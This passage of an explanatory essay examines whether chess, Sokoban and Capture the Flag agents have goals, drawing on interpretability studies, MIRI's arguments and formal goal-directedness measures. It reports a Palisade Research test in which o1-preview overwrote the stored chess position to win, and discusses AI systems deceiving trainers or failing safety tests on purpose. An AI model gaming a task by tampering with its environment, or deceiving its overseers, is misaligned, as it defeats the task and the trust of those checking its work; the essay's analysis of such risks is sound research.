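Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could mate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to the network overweighting defensive considerations around one pawn. This is a single position, but the explanation fits the earlier finding.

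### Box-pushing agents that learned to plan

The chess networks learned by copying a search, so they may have picked up look-ahead from it. Sokoban is a better test of whether look-ahead can develop without a search to copy, because researchers have trained agents on it by reward alone. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

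In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks of several designs on Sokoban. Their own design, the DRC, has a memory laid out like the game's grid and processes each observation several times before acting. These are the shares of new levels that each design solved:

| Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
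| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, with memory but no grid layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, shaped like a method for planning on grids | 12% | 56% |

The three designs with planning built into their structure did worse than general-purpose networks that had to learn their own methods. The LSTM's results show that memory alone wasn't enough either. The DRC's large early lead over the ResNet shrank to three percentage points with more training, so a suitable design mostly reduced the amount of training needed.

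Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the large DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller DRC, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network could therefore learn much more general skills from the same levels. It also generalized better when both networks were trained to copy an expert instead, so its advantage didn't depend on learning from reward.

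But design couldn't make up for a lack of varied training levels. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of even those levels than networks trained on more. The researchers suspect that a large collection includes enough easy levels to prepare an agent for harder ones.

The large DRC also worked well in situations it hadn't trained on. It was trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for the small DRC. Making it wait at the start of a level, with extra time to process the board, raised its success on harder levels by about 5%, which shouldn't happen if it had only a fixed set of reactions to the board.

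### Changing a plan to change the behavior

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had more time, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

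The researchers then edited these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's memory by adding signals that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. Adding these signals in the network's last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random signals of similar size. When the choice was where to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

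During training, these plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet agent, so planning doesn't seem to require the DRC's memory.

It is less clear whether the DRC searches. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also saw it sometimes pace in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, which gave it time to improve its plan. But they found no sign that it generated several plans, estimated the value of each and picked the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result.

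A later study from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that parts of the DRC build a plan in a way that is closer to a search. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends both a few squares at a time until they meet. When a path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

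Researchers tested the role of the agent's memory by repeatedly erasing the memory of the parts that carry its plan, while still letting those parts respond to the current board. The agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the memory of the other parts. This agent needed memory to carry a plan from one step to the next, whereas MuZero builds a new search tree before every move.

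### Competence or content?

The Sokoban results show that a good design can make an agent much better at reaching an objective, as the two-speed memory did for the Capture the Flag agents. But as with MuZero's scores on Procgen, the solve rates don't show what the agents' objective was, because these experiments never separated the targets from things that merely coincided with them.

Other experiments suggest that the content of the goal comes mostly from training. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced one transformer design for two jobs. One version, Maia-3, predicts the moves that people make and is right 57.1% of the time. Another, Leela-CF, chooses strong moves, and the full Leela program plays better with it. The design improved performance at both jobs, even though predicting human moves requires reproducing mistakes that a strong player would avoid.

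The cheese mazes provide similar evidence from reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on different mixes of levels changed the agents' goal, but all the agents still did well on levels where the cheese was in its usual place.

Programmers can still supply an objective directly, as they did in Stockfish and partly in AlphaZero, and a design can also influence what an agent learns to prefer. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a path in the Sokoban agent's memory didn't reflect the path's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step and so should have valued short plans more highly. The agent usually took the shorter route because the two ends of a short path met first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

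In normal levels, "take the path that connects first" and "take the shortest path" lead to nearly the same moves, so this substitution does little harm. A mistake about where the paths should end would be more serious. The DRC starts its plans at squares that its first layers have learned to recognize as targets. If all the targets in training had been beside a red tile, and those layers had learned to recognize the tile instead, the rest of the network could plan just as well, but the agent would push its boxes to the wrong squares.

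## Does consistent play inside one game amount to having a goal?

The experiments so far changed positions, maps, partners and levels, but AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents always stayed inside their games. Some people think consistent play inside a game isn't enough to count as having a goal, because a program that really wanted to win would also do things outside the game that helped it win.

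A simple case can test the arguments. A person playing a chess program leaves the room halfway through a game, just after the program has moved. The program will do nothing more until the person replies. Does it still have the goal of winning while it waits?

### The argument over Stockfish

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess program Stockfish to explain goal-oriented behavior. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects AI smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. By its definition, a system shows goal-oriented behavior if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. MIRI says Stockfish has a clear goal and pursues it "consistently and relentlessly", never going easy on an opponent and changing its plan if the opponent blocks it. MIRI doesn't attribute human-like desires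 to Stockfish.

In the LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals*, the author agrees that "trying to win" explains a chess program's moves very well, but points out that the program doesn't look for more games to win, try to frustrate human opponents, set traps for weaker players or react to illegal moves. Training never rewarded any of this. Many objectives would lead to the same moves on a chessboard but different actions elsewhere, and the author sees no way for training to favor the few that would look like "trying to win" in the wider world.

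The same thing happened in CoinRun, where "get the coin" and "run to the end" matched in every training level. So the author is right that we can't learn from chess games what a program would do about an empty chair. But the author is wrong to infer from the program's inaction that winning isn't its goal. The author says the inaction isn't due to "a lack of intelligence", yet also describes the program as incapable of considering such actions. The only actions AlphaZero's chess network can choose are chess moves, so it has no way to call someone back into a room. By Shah and colleagues' standard, that is a lack of ability and not a sign of a different goal.

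Some of the post's other points are weaker. Its author finds it odd to say that a program is trying to win when it no longer receives a reward for winning. But the XLand agents couldn't observe their points while playing, and they still pursued the goals they were given. The author also writes that a chess program doesn't know that successive boards come from the same game. That is true of some programs, but MuZero's chess agent receives the last 100 positions.

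Setting traps is a better test, because it requires only legal moves. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent judges positions with AlphaZero's own network. Suppose AlphaZero is losing to a beginner, and one move sets a trap that nine beginners in ten would fall into but a strong player would refute. A program with the goal of beating this opponent should set the trap. AlphaZero's search would assume the opponent plays the refutation, which gives it no reason to prefer the trap. (Versions of Leela that start without a queen against human players do partly account for the opponent's weakness.) A more accurate description of AlphaZero's goal is therefore to get the best result against a player like itself. Positions on the board can reveal this difference, so we don't need to consider what the program would do outside the game.

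### Is a small range of actions what makes chess programs safe?

One reader replied to the post that *The Problem* predicts that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within the rules of chess, not that Stockfish itself will become dangerous. A commenter at MIRI who worked on the document agreed, and said that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because "they have a very small action space", so people can list every possible output in advance and check that none is dangerous.

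The commenter added that the chess example is a reply to readers who think AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks or pursue a goal over a long series of steps. One example is enough to refute those claims, but it doesn't show that more general systems will be equally persistent.

The post's author answered that the narrowness of training matters more than the number of outputs. For example, a language model could learn to play chess well without its other actions or its descriptions of itself showing any desire to win.

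The number of outputs seems to be the wrong measure of safety. A Capture the Flag agent has only 540 actions, but it makes 4,500 choices in a match, so nobody could check all 540⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. A language model also chooses from a fixed list at each step, typically of around 100,000 word fragments. The game-playing agents were safe because none of their outputs did anything outside the game.

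A chess player with a wider range of actions can behave differently. Willison (2025) quotes a log from a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which OpenAI's language model o1-preview faced a powerful chess engine. The model could run commands on the computer, and it decided to overwrite the file that stored the position so that it would be winning. AlphaZero couldn't have done this, whatever its goal was, because it could only choose chess moves.

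### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Part of this dispute is about what words like "want" mean. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a program that wins however you move reliably steers the board towards your checkmate, as if that were its goal. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". The online *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, also use "wants" to describe behavior and leave open whether an AI has feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

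Critics have also posed a dilemma. If a chess program wants to win, then we can't predict anything about how an AI will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If the program doesn't want to win, then an AI can make long-term plans without wanting anything.

The dilemma is much less serious once we specify where a goal applies. If we say that AlphaZero pursues winning, we can predict a lot about its moves in ordinary chess positions, less about its moves in fortresses, and nothing about its behavior outside the games it plays. Someone who expects a more general system to pursue its goal in the real world needs evidence about that system's training and abilities.

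This argument is older than AlphaZero. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) criticizes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for suggesting that even a simple chess program might seize resources or harm people to win more games. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human, and none is known to have shut down other software to free up processing power. This is evidence against the idea that skill at chess is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't show that these programs lack goals, because they had no way to shut anything down.

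### How far a goal reaches

Some AI safety researchers distinguish between the objective that people designed or selected a system to achieve and a goal that the system itself has. An insect can play its part in a complex colony without understanding what the colony is for, and an agent trained to win might be similarly competent without understanding winning. To judge whether a system has a goal of its own, these researchers look at six traits, each of which comes in degrees. Applied to DeepMind's agents, they give a mixed picture:

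| Trait | AlphaZero | Capture the Flag agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Nothing beyond which side it is playing | Sees from its character's viewpoint, but nobody has shown that it represents itself |
| Planning: considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | Yes, through programmed search | No programmed search, and no direct evidence of learned planning |
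| Consequentialism: chooses between plans by their outcomes | Yes, by the estimated result of the game | Only indirectly, because training favored actions that led to reward |
| Scale: takes distant and long-term effects into account | To the end of the game | Mostly the next several seconds |
| Coherence: all its parts work towards one plan | High, though the network and the search sometimes disagree | High in most play, judging by its results |
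| Flexibility: changes its plans when circumstances change | Searches again before every move | Adapts to new maps, but kept using routes that the testers had learned to avoid |

On this account, a chess program falls short mainly in self-awareness and in the scale of its goal. Researchers who use this account worry most about systems with goals large enough that money, computing power or influence would help achieve them. AlphaZero's goal ends with the game, and nothing it could acquire outside the game would improve its position on the board.

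*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, for how stable a system's purpose is. A purely reactive system scores 0, a system that can restate a goal but is easy to redirect scores 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context or over a short period scores 2. AlphaZero seems to fit the last description, at least in ordinary positions.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a general agent needs "productive" desires, which can direct behavior in many different contexts. An agent can acquire new beliefs by learning, but they argue that new desires must come from existing desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Reasoning from a desire that applies only to chess would never produce one that applies elsewhere. They conclude that AlphaZero could not become a general agent through self-improvement.

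Critics have asked how AlphaZero could then have acquired its first desire. Its network started out random and had no desires, and training changed that. Training on a wider range of tasks might similarly give a system broader goals that nobody programmed in.

Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training algorithm is an outside influence. If so, their conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds, because developers apply that influence every time they train a system. The argument rules out AlphaZero reasoning its way from chess to world affairs, but not a developer training a similar network on many tasks and getting an agent with broader goals. XLand is a small example of this, though people specified each of the agent's goals.

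Another objection is that the idea of an unproductive desire is too permissive, because it would also give a thermostat a desire to switch on the air conditioning at a certain temperature, and perhaps a rock a desire to stay where it is. AlphaZero differs from both because knowing its goal lets us predict moves that are hard to predict any other way. Nobody could describe AlphaZero completely with a short list of fixed reactions, as we can a thermostat.

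### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The agents-and-devices test compares a goal with a fixed rule, while MacDermott and colleagues use a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness to measure how strongly a system's behavior indicates a goal.

To calculate it, we first guess what the system is after and write the guess as a utility function U. We then build a model of a system that pursues U with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, so that we assume nothing else about it. For a single choice, the model takes action d in situation s with probability

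$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

The number β represents skill. At zero the model acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. For a series of choices, the model also takes later choices into account. We then find the β that best predicts the real system's policy π and compare those predictions with random guessing:

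$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum covers all the system's decisions D, where s_D is the situation it faces and n_D is the number of options it has. If we don't know what the system is pursuing, we can try a family of utility functions and take the highest score.

The highest possible score is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of options. For the mouse with two ways to go, that was ln 2, or 0.69. A chess player who makes 40 moves, with 30 options each time, could score 40 × ln 30, or about 136, but only if each position had a single best move and the player always found it. When every move wins, as in the positions where AlphaZero-style programs play slack moves, the model predicts a random choice and the move adds nothing to the score.

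Doing well at an easy task is also weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for pursuing that goal fell, because more policies would have reached it without aiming for it. By the same logic, a program's wins against Stockfish are better evidence that it pursues winning than its wins against a beginner.

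One of their theorems supports the argument in *Chess bots do not have goals*. Suppose a program's owner receives a prize that depends only on the result of the game. The theorem implies that the program's moves must score at least as high for pursuing the result as for pursuing the prize, even if the program is really pursuing the prize.

Unless we add a minus sign, the measure gives a program that skillfully tries to lose the same score for winning as one that tries to win. Any program with a fixed response to every position also gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes, so we have to choose outcomes that matter independently of the program. The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that only happen to predict behavior in familiar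 conditions, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

### Can any test find a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problems are more fundamental. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze with no cheese, where a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one that isn't. The formal measure gives both a score of 0, but that is also the highest score possible in that maze, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

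They also consider two mice that each decide where to go partly by predicting the other. Calculating what a goal-directed mouse would do quickly becomes intractable, and the same difficulty arises in chess and Capture the Flag. For a particular test, though, researchers can keep the opponent fixed and treat it as part of the environment. DeepMind's testers, for example, played against Capture the Flag agents whose networks were frozen.

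Examining a network's weights may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They argue that so many different networks can pursue the same goal that those networks have no identifiable feature in common.

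This experiment is weak evidence about game-playing agents. The small networks sorted data points into groups and didn't act in any environment. Finding a trace shared by 1,000 networks is also much harder than finding out how one network works. Bush and colleagues found plans inside a single Sokoban agent and changed the agent's route by editing those plans.

Arghal and colleagues recommend combining tests of behavior with tests of a system's internals, because behavior alone can't always separate a missing goal from a missing ability. Inside the language model they tested, they found a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Researchers can use such a map to check whether a system that made a mistake was heading for the wrong place or was wrong about where the right place was. It is similarly unclear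 whether AlphaZero's trouble with fortresses reflects its goal or its ability.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because it scores a system relative to stated candidate objectives. That seems to be enough for game-playing agents. Anyone can check whether AlphaZero's moves in a given set of positions fit winning better than they fit collecting pieces, even though we had to choose which two goals to compare.

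*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable. Sobal and colleagues' planner would probably pass such a test, since changing the target image changes where it goes. AlphaZero is less clear, because its representation of winning is spread across a learned value estimate and programmed rules.

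### The empty chair

The accounts disagree about the program whose opponent has left the room:

| Account | Does the program still want to win? |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes. It will go on playing to win as soon as the opponent moves. |
| *Chess bots do not have goals* | No. It ignores obvious ways to get the game going again. |
| The six traits | To a limited degree. Its goal covers only the game. |
| Jebari and Lundborg | At most, it has a desire that applies only to chess. |
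| MacDermott and colleagues | Its earlier moves are still evidence that it does, and its waiting adds none. |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | There is no objective answer, only better and worse models of the program. |

A program that wants to win and one that merely responds to boards would both wait, because neither can do anything else, so watching the program wait can't show which kind it is. In the formal measure, having only one option contributes log 1, which is 0.

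We would need to train a new agent in a simulated room where opponents sometimes leave and ringing a bell brings them back. Adding the bell to AlphaZero after training would be a poor test, because its network would never have learned what the bell does.

A chess clock could then help us tell a goal from a habit. In a timed game, an absent opponent eventually runs out of time and loses. If the agent had trained with the bell only in untimed games, and had learned about clocks only in games where nobody left, we could test it in a timed game with an empty chair. An agent that pursues winning should wait, while one that has learned to ring whenever the chair is empty should ring. If the agent waited in timed games and rang in untimed ones, we would have good evidence that its pursuit of winning extended beyond the board.

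This would still be evidence about the new agent and not about AlphaZero, which never had a bell, a room or an opponent who could leave. At most, we can say that AlphaZero pursues winning through legal moves, in positions where its estimates are accurate. That is a goal in the sense used here. AlphaZero's behavior couldn't show whether it would also want to win by means other than moves on the board.

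### Why these agents never deceived their trainers

The same reasoning applies to whether agents like these would deceive the people who train them. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served its purposes. Nobody has reported AlphaZero, MuZero or the Capture the Flag agents doing this, but they couldn't have done it. Their inputs were board positions or views of a game, with no information about a trainer, and their only actions were moves in that game, which couldn't tell a trainer anything false. Neither an agent that pursued winning with complete consistency nor one that had only habits could have deceived its trainers, so the lack of deception is almost no evidence about whether these agents had goals, or about how a system that knew about its trainers would behave.
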